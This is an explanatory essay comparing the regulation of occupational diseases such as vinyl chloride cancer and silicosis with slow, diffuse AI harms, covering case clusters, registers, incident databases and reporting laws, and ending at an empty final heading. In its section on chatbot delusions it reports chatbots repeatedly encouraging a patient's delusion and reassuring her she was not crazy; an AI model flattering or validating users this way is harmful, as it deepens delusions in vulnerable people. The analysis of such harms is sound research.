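# Occupational disease as a guide to regulating AI harms that cause no dramatic incident

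## What a harm without an incident is

An occupational disease is an illness caused by conditions at work, usually after long exposure, such as scarred lungs in miners or cancer in people who handled asbestos decades earlier. Statisticians count these illnesses separately from workplace accidents, which happen at a known place and time. In the United States, the illnesses kill far more people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 deaths from workplace injury in 2024, according to its *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of trade unions, estimates that occupational disease kills 135,000 people a year, in a 2026 report quoted by the news site Common Dreams (2026). That is roughly 27 deaths from disease for each death from injury.

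Some of the harms that critics attribute to artificial intelligence resemble occupational diseases more than workplace accidents. A diffuse AI harm is damage from AI use that is spread over many people or builds up over time, with no single identifiable event. Regulators took decades to act on asbestos, cotton dust in textile mills and radon in uranium mines, and they needed evidence to do it. Whether anyone could produce the same kinds of evidence about AI is an open question.

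### Counting deaths and estimating them

The two American figures differ in more than size. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed more than 25,500 documents to count 5,070 deaths, about five documents per death. They lacked a second document confirming the link with work for only 34 of the deaths. The count includes delayed deaths, such as the 215 recorded in 2024 that followed from an injury in an earlier year. But it leaves out deaths from illness unless an injury set off the illness, so every death counted must follow from a dated event.

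The figure of 135,000 deaths is an estimate, not a count. The AFL-CIO's *Death on the Job* (2022), which put the figure at 120,000, took it from an international comparison published in 2017 by Jukka Takala, a former head of workplace safety at the International Labour Organization, and colleagues. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* (Takala, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used in a later round of that comparison. The method starts with all deaths from a given disease in a region of the world. Published studies supply the share of people exposed to a hazard at work and how much the hazard raises their risk. These are used to calculate an attributable fraction, which here means the share of all the deaths that would not have occurred without the hazard.

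Suppose one worker in ten breathes a dust that doubles the risk of dying from some lung disease, and the disease kills one in a hundred of the workers who never breathe it. Among 1,000 workers, the disease kills 9 of the 900 who are unexposed and 2 of the 100 who are exposed. One of these 11 deaths, or about 9 percent, is due to the dust, but nobody can tell which of the two exposed workers it killed.

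Takala and his colleagues repeat this for 120 pairs of hazard and disease, add up the deaths for the region, and divide the total among countries in proportion to their labour forces. They call the country figures approximate, and the results depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Their method gives 4,443 work-related deaths for Sweden in 2019, while the World Health Organization, using fewer pairs, estimated 1,856 for 2016. The American estimate has also risen. The AFL-CIO was still using 50,000 to 60,000 in 2010 (Common Dreams, 2010), although the International Labour Organization had already estimated 96,282 deaths for 2001 (*96,282 Died in United States from Workplace Diseases in 2001*, in the trade magazine EHS Today). The rise to 135,000 is therefore probably due more to a change of method than to a change in how many workers die. Even the lowest of these American estimates is about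 ten times the number of deaths from injury.

### Why slow harms rarely get a disaster

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and drew national attention. The AFL-CIO estimated at the time that occupational disease was killing that many workers every four or five hours. The explosion was a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem in front of people in government. The diseases had no such event, and Kingdon thought that statistics alone, which he called indicators, often failed to get the government's attention.

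Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, made this loose idea testable. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It harms one place or community, or reveals that such harm could follow, and the public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same moment. He wrote "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether an event will have political force. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil pollution law. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were invisible and which happened after political positions had hardened, led to much less. The results of Upper Big Branch were also somewhat disappointing, as twelve years later the AFL-CIO was still asking Congress for a mine safety law that would prevent another such disaster.

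A slow illness meets almost no part of the definition of an incident. A woman might develop cancer from something she breathed in a factory. By the time of the diagnosis, she may have retired and the factory may have closed. Her former coworkers fall ill in other years and other towns, and see doctors who have never heard of one another. People who never worked at the factory get the same cancer, so each doctor can attribute it to tobacco, age or bad luck. There is no wreckage for an inspector to examine or a reporter to photograph. The AFL-CIO gives similar reasons for the neglect of occupational disease, adding that doctors often misdiagnose it and that the United States has no comprehensive national system for tracking it.

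The COVID-19 pandemic partly tested whether a harm must be sudden to reach the political agenda, because it arrived over weeks and lasted for years. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), including Birkland, compared the pandemic with his definition. It was rare but not sudden, it was not confined to one place, and American officials knew of the virus before most of the public did. Only the condition about harm clearly applied.

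The pandemic dominated politics anyway. DeLeo and his colleagues counted mentions of outbreaks such as SARS, Ebola, avian flu and COVID-19 in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with case numbers. They estimated that each additional 1.7 million or so COVID-19 cases went with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the newspaper. The true effects are probably larger, because coefficients in their type of model are logarithms; the figure for Congress corresponds to about a doubling. They had only nine months of pandemic data and warned that attention might fade. They also found that Congress had passed eleven laws in response by the autumn of 2020, nearly all of them for relief and none designed to prevent the next pandemic.

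They conclude from this that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. If cases pile up fast enough, people come to see them as one event. Slow harms are less likely to benefit from this. COVID-19 cases multiplied within months, and health authorities published running totals, whereas deaths from an industrial dust accumulate over decades and nobody in the United States keeps a tally. Avian flu may be the better precedent in the study. It never infected more than 120 people a year, yet an increase of about eight cases was associated with a rise of about 32 percent in mentions in Congress, and lawmakers revised the liability rules for vaccines. They were worried about the epidemic that might come. A gradual harm can evidently get attention in the same way if people can picture where it leads.

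### Exposure, dose and latency

Specialists in occupational health describe slow harms with a few terms that other fields can borrow, at least as words. Exposure is how much contact a person has with a hazard, by intensity and duration. Dose is the amount the person takes in. Because researchers can seldom measure dose directly, they often use intensity multiplied by time as a substitute. By this measure, ten years in air with two units of dust and five years in air with four units both come to twenty unit-years. Latency is the time between the exposure and the appearance of the harm.

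In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created two bodies to act on such knowledge. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace standards and enforces them. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends standards, but cannot impose them.

### Four AI harms that build up unseen

The legal scholar Sylvia Lu, in *How the Law Can Tame Artificial Intelligence*, calls the AI counterpart "intangible, cumulative harm". She sorts it into harms to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. In each area, she argues, systems make small decisions about people in the background, and the effects add up before anybody notices. Courts and regulators are used to physical injury and financial loss. Since trade secrecy law protects many of the systems, victims often cannot detect the harm, let alone trace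 it to a company. Her account explains well why evidence would be hard to find, but it doesn't supply that evidence. For example, she states as fact that the design of social media drives teenagers into anxiety and depression, a causal claim that a regulator would have to prove.

Worsening mental health or dependence among chatbot users can be a harm without an incident. For example, a man who lives alone might start talking to a companion app for a few minutes at night. A year later, he talks to it for three hours a night and has stopped ringing his sister. No single message in the log would alarm anyone, and if he becomes depressed, his doctor can think of many other possible causes.

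Biased ranking of job applicants is even harder for the victim to see. Suppose a popular screening program marks down applicants for gaps in employment. A woman who spent three years caring for her father sends out sixty applications and gets sixty refusals, each with a possible innocent explanation. She never learns that most of the employers used the same program. According to the law review article *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), some AI injuries can be shown statistically only at the level of the group. The same is true of the exposed workers in the dust example, where there are excess cases but no one can identify which workers they are.

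Reliance on AI can erode a person's skill and, unlike exposure to dust, hide the harm for as long as it continues. For example, a doctor who reads scans with software that marks suspicious spots may become worse at spotting them herself. Her results may still stay as good as before, or improve, because the software compensates. The loss becomes apparent when the software is down or misses something.

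The last test case is psychological or physical strain among people whom algorithms manage or who label and moderate data. A moderator watches violent videos for a contractor for ten months, leaves, and starts to sleep badly in her next job, where nobody asks what she did before. Of the four cases, this is the easiest to compare with occupational disease, because it is one in the ordinary sense. Takala and his colleagues already include five psychological and social hazards of work in their estimates: job strain, an imbalance between effort and reward, insecurity, long hours and bullying. However, they had to extend the fractions for these hazards from 35 European countries to the rest of the world.

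Lawmakers notice some of these harms more than others. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), which sorts the harms behind such bills into six categories. Biased decisions and psychological harms each have a category, but loss of skill does not. The strain on data labellers is left out because the scheme covers only harms from using AI, not from making it. Curl and Rozenshtein say that their list is only illustrative, so the gaps prove little but still give a fair idea of what comes to mind when people list AI harms.

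Thinking in terms of incidents may narrow the view further. The public AI incident databases researchers have built since 2020 collect events, so they leave out gradual changes, as when a man slowly stops ringing his sister. In *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law*, Baghdasaryan (2025) makes a similar complaint about social media, where much of the damage comes from repetition and scale. He wants platforms and human rights bodies to look beyond single incidents.

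### What a slow harm needs in place of a disaster

When a harm causes no disaster, somebody has to assemble the evidence for it piece by piece, and four questions help to judge whether that is possible. The first is whether anyone can measure the exposure. An inspector can draw a mill's air through a filter and weigh the dust, but it's less clear what to measure when the hazard is a conversation or a ranking. The second is whether there is an unexposed group for comparison. To learn that a dust doubles the risk of a disease, researchers need people who never breathed it, and such people may become scarce once a technology is in nearly every office and pocket.

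The other two questions concern power more than knowledge. The first is whether anyone is organised to press the case. Workers at one plant know each other and may have a union, while rejected job applicants have never met. The second is whether someone can be made to pay or to change. An employer is easy to identify, but a chatbot or screening tool has a developer, a company that sells it and perhaps another that runs it, and each can blame the others.

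All of this assumes that occupational diseases came to be regulated without focusing events, which may be wrong. An illness that takes thirty years to develop can still become news in a single morning, when a doctor reports several cases of a rare cancer at one factory or a court opens a company's files. Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which scholars have applied mostly to sudden disasters, may not fit such moments. DeLeo and his colleagues point out that rival theories of policy change count a wider range of events, and at least one treats an important court ruling as a shock. They also cite research in which single events changed little and an accumulation of them did more. If the campaigns against asbestos, cotton dust and radon depended on moments like these, then the politics was not slow even though the diseases were, and anyone who hopes to repeat the process for AI would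 need to know where such moments came from.

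## Case reports and clusters of rare illness

John Creech was a company doctor at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which turned a gas called vinyl chloride into PVC, the plastic in pipes and flooring. In September 1971 a patient of his died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck only about 25 Americans a year. Two more men from the plant died of it in March and December 1973. Creech realised that all three had made PVC there. He told Goodrich and then, on 22 January 1974, NIOSH. On 1 October OSHA cut the legal limit for vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million of air to 1.

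Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, gave this chronology when he upheld the limit for a federal appeals court in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). Within a week Goodrich reported a fourth death, apparently one from January 1968. Falk, Creech and colleagues then found another from 1964 in the death records (*Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant*, 1974). So five men had died over ten years before anyone connected the deaths. The symptoms misled doctors, who first suspected a bleeding ulcer in the man who died in 1971. They diagnosed cirrhosis in two others and discovered the cancer only at autopsy, according to CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974).

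### Why four cases were enough

The CDC's first public report, on 9 February, described four cases in a section of the plant that employed about 270 people. The United States then had about 210 million people, so 25 cases a year meant one for every 8.4 million. At that rate, about 5,000 groups of 270 workers, each followed for six years, would be expected to produce one case. Because of staff turnover, more than 270 people had worked in the section, but even ten times as many would barely change the conclusion.

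If the four men had instead died of a cancer that kills one man in 1,000 each year, chance alone would have produced about 1.6 such deaths among 270 men in six years, and about one group in twelve would have had four or more. The country had 37 PVC plants. If all of them had been this size, about three would have shown the same cluster even if the gas were harmless. If the gas had doubled the risk, it would have added only 1.6 deaths, which no plant doctor could be expected to notice.

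Falk and his colleagues tested every current employee, including the 850 or so who did other work, and found two more angiosarcomas, one in a man who felt well. They also found four men with liver disease but no tumour, which made eleven cases in all. Ten of the eleven had spent all or most of their time in the four buildings where Goodrich made PVC, and the other had spent about half of his time there. Together the eleven had worked 187 years in those buildings, which employed 160 people in 1973, and 21 years in the rest of the plant, which employed about 950.

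The work histories were also weak evidence of an effect of dose. Workers were most likely to breathe a lot of the gas inside the reaction tanks, which they entered to chip off residue until the late 1960s. On average, the six patients who had done this job for at least 20 months fell ill after 15 years at the plant, while the five who had done it for nine months or less fell ill after 23.5 years. Eleven people are too few to prove much, and nearly everyone at the plant had cleaned tanks at some point.

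The other known causes of the tumour were arsenic and thorium dioxide. Only one of the patients had handled either, when he sprayed insecticide on the family farm as a boy. Because a rare disease has few known causes, a doctor can rule them out in an interview, which is much harder with lung cancer or depression.

### Warnings before the deaths

Animal experiments had already shown that vinyl chloride damaged the liver. In *The Toxicity of Vinyl Chloride as Determined by Repeated Exposure*, Torkelson, Oyen and Rowe (1961) reported exposing animals to the gas for seven hours a day at Dow Chemical. At 500 ppm, then the accepted limit for workers, rats showed liver damage under the microscope after four and a half months, although their organs looked normal to the naked eye. Rabbits showed liver damage at 200 ppm, and rats' livers were slightly heavier than normal at 100 ppm. The researchers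 found no effect only at 50 ppm. They thought people might suffer slight injury at 500 ppm without feeling anything, so the injury would go undetected.

Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm, but the industry kept to 500. In 1970 University of Michigan researchers, whom the manufacturers had hired to study a bone disease in the hands of PVC workers, also recommended 50 ppm, and again the industry did not adopt it. The same year an Italian scientist, P. L. Viola, reported cancers in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm, sixty times the limit, but wrote that his results had no implications for people. By January 1973 the companies knew, but kept confidential, that another Italian, Cesare Maltoni, had found liver tumours in rats at 250 ppm, half the legal limit.

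Accounts differ on what the government learned and when. Clark wrote that the industry told NIOSH about Maltoni's discovery in July 1973. But NIOSH's director, Key (1974), told the Senate in *NIOSH Testimony by M. M. Key, August 21, 1974* that the institute had heard of the European studies in the summer of 1973 without learning that the animals had developed liver cancer. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005) agree with him in *Vinyl Chloride*. Sass worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the paper is openly critical of the industry, but the director's testimony supports it on this point.

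### From cluster to exposure limit

NIOSH inspected the Louisville plant two days after the first report. Other companies began to search their records, and by mid-April Union Carbide, Goodyear and Firestone had all reported deaths. On 5 April OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm on vinyl chloride. Days later a laboratory working for the manufacturers reported angiosarcoma in 2 of 200 mice that had breathed that concentration. On 10 May OSHA proposed that workers should breathe no detectable vinyl chloride. The final rule was a little looser, with an average limit of 1 ppm over eight hours and a ceiling of 5 ppm over any fifteen minutes.

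The cluster gave OSHA a reason to act quickly, but it didn't show what exposure limit to set, because nobody knew how much gas the dead men had breathed in the 1950s. Industry witnesses argued that no one had seen cancer below 50 ppm in people or animals, and Dow offered a study of a few hundred of its workers who had stayed healthy below 200 ppm. OSHA answered in its *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) that the tumours took about twenty years to appear and that nobody had yet traced roughly three quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Dow's group was small and lacked many long-serving workers. OSHA concluded that it could not wait for indisputable answers while lives were at stake.

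The manufacturers sued over the 1 ppm limit and lost in January 1975. Clark accepted that the evidence, which included thirteen deaths, did not prove that 1 ppm was necessary. "The factual finger points, it does not conclude," he wrote, but he held that the law still required the government to protect workers. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the rule in March. An industry-sponsored study had put the cost at more than $25 billion, yet virtually every American plant met the limit in under two years. In a note the CDC added to its report in 1997, Philip Landrigan, a former NIOSH official, wrote that new cases among PVC workers had almost disappeared.

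Vinyl chloride may also cause more common cancers, and the argument over those went very differently. Sass and colleagues describe a 1991 industry-funded study that found 23 deaths from cancers of the brain and nervous system among exposed workers, when about 13 would have been expected. Two years later, two of the study's researchers withdrew the conclusion, saying that better diagnosis in industry might explain the excess. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency based its estimate of the gas's potency on liver tumours alone. By then the dispute over brain cancer had lasted more than twenty years. The companies, the chemical and many of the workers were the same as for the rarer cancer, but brain cancer also occurs in people who have never been near a PVC plant.

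### Sentinel health events

In 1976 the physician David Rutstein proposed that some illnesses and deaths should set off an inquiry every time they occur. He called them sentinel health events. A case of polio is one, because it means vaccination has failed somewhere. The idea came from New York in the 1930s, where obstetricians examined every death in childbirth and deaths then fell rapidly. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984) extended the idea to the workplace with a list of 50 conditions, each tied to known industries and substances.

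The original list of occupational sentinel health events had two groups. Some diseases, such as the lung scarring that miners get from dust, hardly occur without exposure at work, so a single death certificate is enough to prompt an inquiry. Others, such as lung cancer, have common causes outside work, so an investigator needs to know what job the person did. Only 12 of the 50 states routinely recorded occupation in coded form on death certificates. *Occupational Sentinel Health Events* (Mullan and Murthy, 1991) lengthened the list to 64 conditions and kept liver angiosarcoma in the group that needs no job history.

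Even a distinctive disease helps only if a doctor recognises it. Rutstein and colleagues cite a test in which 67 physicians on a lung pathology course examined a textbook case of asbestosis under the microscope. Six identified it, although about three quarters or more identified the diseases unrelated to work. When a disease takes as long to appear as those caused by asbestos, an inspection of the old workplace may also find nothing.

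The list is also much better at catching known hazards than new ones. Mullan and Murthy held back single case reports, and single reports of several cases at one workplace, until other studies confirmed them. Creech's report would have been held back too. That is reasonable for a reference list, but an agency that waited for the same confirmation before acting would have lost the use of the cluster, which was to prompt people to look for cases elsewhere.

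### Engineered stone

Silicosis, a scarring of the lungs by silica dust, is on the list as a disease that is occupational by nature. Engineered stone, which is crushed quartz set in resin and sold mainly for kitchen worktops, has brought it back, because cutting the stone dry fills a workshop with silica. In 2012 doctors in Israel's lung transplant programme described 25 patients who had cut it for a living. Australian doctors saw their first cases a few years later, and when Queensland began screening stonemasons in 2018 it found many more. Australian ministers agreed in December 2023 to ban the product, after the national safety agency advised that no level of silica in it was known to be safe. The ban took effect on 1 July 2024.

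In 2023, Jane Fazio and colleagues described 52 California patients in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Nearly all were Latino immigrants, their median age was 45, and ten had died. The state first tightened its dust rules. In September 2026 its workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, published a draft emergency regulation that would prohibit fabricating the stone, according to *California presenta un borrador de reglamento de emergencia* (2026), a press release from the law firm Brayton Purcell LLP. LAist's *Largest US doctors’ group supports banning countertop material* (2026) reported that the American Medical Association backed a ban in November. Federal OSHA's 2016 silica rule limits the dust but does not ban any material.

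Doctors have known for generations that silica causes silicosis. Australia still took about nine years from its first cases, and California had reached only a draft three years after the report on the 52 patients, compared with eight months for vinyl chloride. The stone cutters mostly worked in small shops with no plant physician, and many were immigrants whose doctors saw them one at a time. The case for a ban also depended on whether wet cutting, ventilation and masks could ever be reliable enough in shops like these, which was not the question in Louisville.

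### Delusions among chatbot users

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Cases began to accumulate two years later. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London gathered 17, drawn largely from the press. Some of these people believed they had received a revelation, and others believed the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen twelve people in hospital that year after they lost touch with reality while using chatbots. Most were younger men, and many had other problems, such as a recent job loss or drug use. Many of the suicides linked to chatbots became public through lawsuits by bereaved families, so doctors did not select or describe those cases.

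The most detailed early report comes from Joseph Pierre and colleagues, also in San Francisco, in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was in contact with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had hardly slept and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Her chat logs contained repeated encouragement, including the assurance that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic drugs. She relapsed three months later, after stopping the antipsychotics, restarting the stimulant and continuing to use chatbots intensively.

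Østergaard and colleagues then searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They judged that 38 patients might have come to harm. Delusions were the most common problem, and there were also cases of self-harm, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Other patients seemed to have benefited, for example by feeling less lonely.

The arithmetic used for Louisville shows how little these case counts can prove. About 25 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. A chatbot with 100 million users would therefore have some 25,000 new cases a year among its users even if it were harmless, and a fair number of those people would have used it heavily just beforehand. We would expect to find a few dozen or a few hundred such cases whether or not the chatbot caused any. Nor does the arithmetic show that the chatbot is safe. If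 it raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 2,500 extra cases a year, and no psychiatrist would see enough of them to notice.

### What can stand in for rarity

Other features of a case can provide some of the evidence that rarity provided in Louisville. The delay between heavy chatbot use and a breakdown seems to be weeks or months, short enough for the patient and family to remember the order of events. But people who are becoming psychotic often stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and fixate on an idea before anyone calls them ill, so long nights with a chatbot may be an early symptom rather than a cause. The content of a delusion is also weak evidence, because people with psychosis have long built delusions around radio, television and the internet.

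Chat transcripts are better evidence of exposure than occupational medicine ever had. Falk and colleagues had to reconstruct exposure from job titles, whereas a chat log records it word for word, with dates. A psychiatrist can see whether the patient or the chatbot first raised the idea that a dead brother was speaking, and whether the chatbot agreed with the patient's doubts. A transcript can establish that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, a fault its developer could correct whatever the statistics show about overall risk. It can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, and doctors see only the logs that patients or families choose to share.

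Recovery after stopping a drug is a standard test for side effects, and a relapse on resuming it is stronger evidence. This test could not be used for cancer from vinyl chloride, because the tumour did not go away when the exposure ended, but it might work for delusions linked to chatbot use. In the case Pierre reported, however, the patient was hospitalised and given antipsychotic drugs when she stopped using the chatbot, and her relapse followed changes in medication as well as renewed use. A few cases in which only chatbot use changed would be stronger evidence than many like hers.

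One case linked to AI involved an illness as rare as angiosarcoma. In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported that a 60-year-old man had developed bromide poisoning, which had nearly vanished since the mid-twentieth century. He had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. Because bromide poisoning has so few causes, the doctors could identify the chemical with confidence. They never saw his conversation, so they relied on his account of ChatGPT's role.

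Creech's method depends on patients, and two of the other AI harms don't produce any. A rejected job applicant has no symptom to show a doctor, and a radiologist whose skill at reading scans is declining feels fine. Content moderators are much more like the men in Louisville, because they have a common employer and known dates of work, and a moderator's nightmares may replay a particular video. A clinic that treated several moderators from one contractor could plausibly spot a cluster.

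Landrigan advised doctors in 1997 to take at least a brief history of exposures from every new patient, since most occupational illnesses look just like ordinary ones. The Danish researchers could find only the chatbot use that clinicians had written down, so their 38 patients leave out anyone whose doctor never asked about it.

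## Registers, complaints and incident databases

Official records of occupational disease also leave out cases whose cause nobody wrote down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the main American record, the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, each year from logs that employers keep. To reach a log, an illness must pass a series of obstacles that Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, call filters. The worker must notice that she is ill, suspect her job, decide that reporting the illness is worth the trouble, and tell her supervisor. The supervisor must believe her, accept that she needs treatment or time off, and record the case. If nine in ten cases passed each of these seven steps, fewer than half would reach the log.

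### Where the cases go missing

Chronic disease usually goes unrecorded at the first step, because a worker may have retired by the time he feels ill, and then no employer has a log to put him in. Hilaski and Wang (1982) warned in *How valid are estimates of occupational illness?* that the survey virtually excluded chronic illness and illness with a long latency. Bill Wiatrowski, a Bureau official, admitted much the same about thirty years later in Safety+Health's *‘The untold story’*. Only about 5 percent of the 3.1 million cases the Bureau estimated for 2010 were illnesses, although disease probably kills far more American workers than injury does.

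Workers who do connect an illness to their job often don't report it. Azaroff and her colleagues cite a study of 98 employees at several industrial plants. More than 85 percent had a work-related injury or illness, and 30 percent had lost time or needed lighter duties because of it, but fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a problem. Some feared discipline or a reputation as a complainer, and the company rewarded low numbers of reports.

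Doctors miss or fail to report many of the remaining cases. Azaroff and colleagues cite another study, which reviewed the medical charts of 67 asthma patients in Massachusetts, 14 of whom had work-related asthma. Physicians had asked only two of the 14 about their jobs, and had reported none of the 14 to the state's register of occupational illness.

The usual way to measure the undercount is to compare the Bureau's survey with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt by their work. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey misses 20 to 70 percent of cases in such studies. That range is almost certainly too low for diseases that develop slowly. Insurers typically contest claims for illnesses with long latency or several possible causes, so a retired worker's cancer is likely to be missing from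 both the survey and the claims, and comparing the two can't reveal it.

### Registers that get round the employer

Lead poisoning escapes most of these filters because laboratories report it, so nobody has to suspect the job first. In 38 American states, officials compile adult blood tests that show high levels of lead, according to *Occupational Disease Surveillance* (2023), a report by the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists. About 80 percent of the high results come from exposure at work. The main weakness is that some employers never offer the test.

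No blood test can show that a cancer came from work, and the national data on cancer cases don't include the patient's occupation. For most cancers, the council therefore recommends estimates based on attributable fractions, the method behind the figure of 135,000 deaths a year.

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is an exception because asbestos causes most cases. Britain has kept a register of mesothelioma deaths since the late 1960s. In 1995 Julian Peto and colleagues used it to project that deaths among British men, then about 1,000 a year, would roughly triple by 2020, though the actual rise was smaller. They also found that many of the dead had been carpenters, plumbers and electricians, who had never worked in an asbestos factory. Britain banned the last legal type of asbestos in 1999, the year the European Union ordered its members to do the same, so it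 is hard to say how much the register contributed to the ban. But the register did identify these tradesmen as victims, whom factory studies had missed, because a mesothelioma diagnosis usually indicated asbestos exposure.

### How AI incidents get into a database

No government keeps a comparable register of harms from AI. The nearest substitutes are two public databases that rely mainly on the news. One of them, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and takes submissions from volunteers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in it, drawn from 5,866 submissions (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). The 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of these, and most of those contributors had come across an article and passed it on.

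Editors then decide which reports count as incidents. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event in which an AI system is implicated. An editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and must judge that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. A study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases is classed as an issue instead. Under these rules, a survey showing that thousands of chatbot users had grown lonelier would be an issue, while a single user's suicide after long chats could be an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own definition "eventy" after a backlog of reports that did not fit it had built up.

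The other database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its definition of an incident is wider and covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm. But OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a method built around single events. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards that could have led to harm, and everything else. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and anything published later is likely to become a separate entry. This method works for a crash but not for a harm that takes years to appear.

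### What the single event leaves out

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, recording the harm, victim and cause of each. The most common cause was malicious use, in 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes for fraud, political deception or pornography. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system.

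The researchers warn that both sources define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be sudden, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear. They name the loss of critical thinking, addiction and isolation as harms that may fall mostly on users. The finding that users suffer relatively little harm may therefore be partly a result of these definitions. A regulator who ranked risks by the number of entries would put deepfakes near the top and dependence near the bottom, whatever the true numbers were.

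Harm to workers is also hard to find in the databases. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database in August 2024. The OECD monitor listed workers as affected in 600 American incidents since the start of 2023, but 35 percent of these were threats that had not yet come true. Many entries concerned the entertainment industry, where the Hollywood strikes had made news. The AI Incident Database had no direct way to filter for workers, so Ledford searched it by keyword, judged the results by hand, and found 57 labour-related incidents among 721. One field described the data that went into a system but left out the people who had prepared it, so the strain on data labellers was easy to overlook. Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

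The AI Incident Database has an entry on an Amazon recruiting tool that marked women down. The case became public because people familiar with the project talked to Reuters in 2018.

Even a complete set of entries would not show whether a harm was becoming more common, because entries also increase when more people use a system or when reporters take an interest in it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. California requires companies to report these cars' collisions and the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database held 75 incidents with such cars over more than ten years. The average delay in reporting was 170 days, and more than half the months had no incident. The researchers concluded that counts alone cannot measure risk without data on how widely a system is used. Crashes are among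 the easiest harms to count, since each has a date and a place.

### What companies must report

The EU AI Act, the broadest reporting law, requires companies to tell national authorities about serious incidents with high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking program that discriminated could qualify. But the time limit for reporting on a high-risk system starts only once the company has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that never checks its rankings for bias will therefore have little to report. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the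 reports.

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a handful of developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches, loss of control over a model and harm from catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow. If a chatbot slightly worsened the depression of a million people, its developer would not have to report it under either law.

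Lists of AI incident reporting laws differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes China and South Korea, while Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that only the EU, California and New York had a mandate specific to AI. The lists probably differ because they define an incident differently. China, for instance, requires companies to report illegal content.

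Gailmard, Spence and colleagues give good reasons for narrow mandates in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that broad or vague duties would discourage companies from taking part or swamp regulators with poor reports. They would start with mandatory reports of severe, precisely defined events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. The drawback for diffuse harms is that each case looks minor, so it would be left to voluntary reporting, which misses the most cases.

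Voluntary reporting depends heavily on who receives the reports. Wei and Heim point to American aviation, where people report safety problems to NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines and can keep their names confidential. Content moderators might speak more freely to a similar body than to the contractor that employs them. Such a body wouldn't help job applicants, who don't know that they have anything to report.

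### Estimating harm from a company's data

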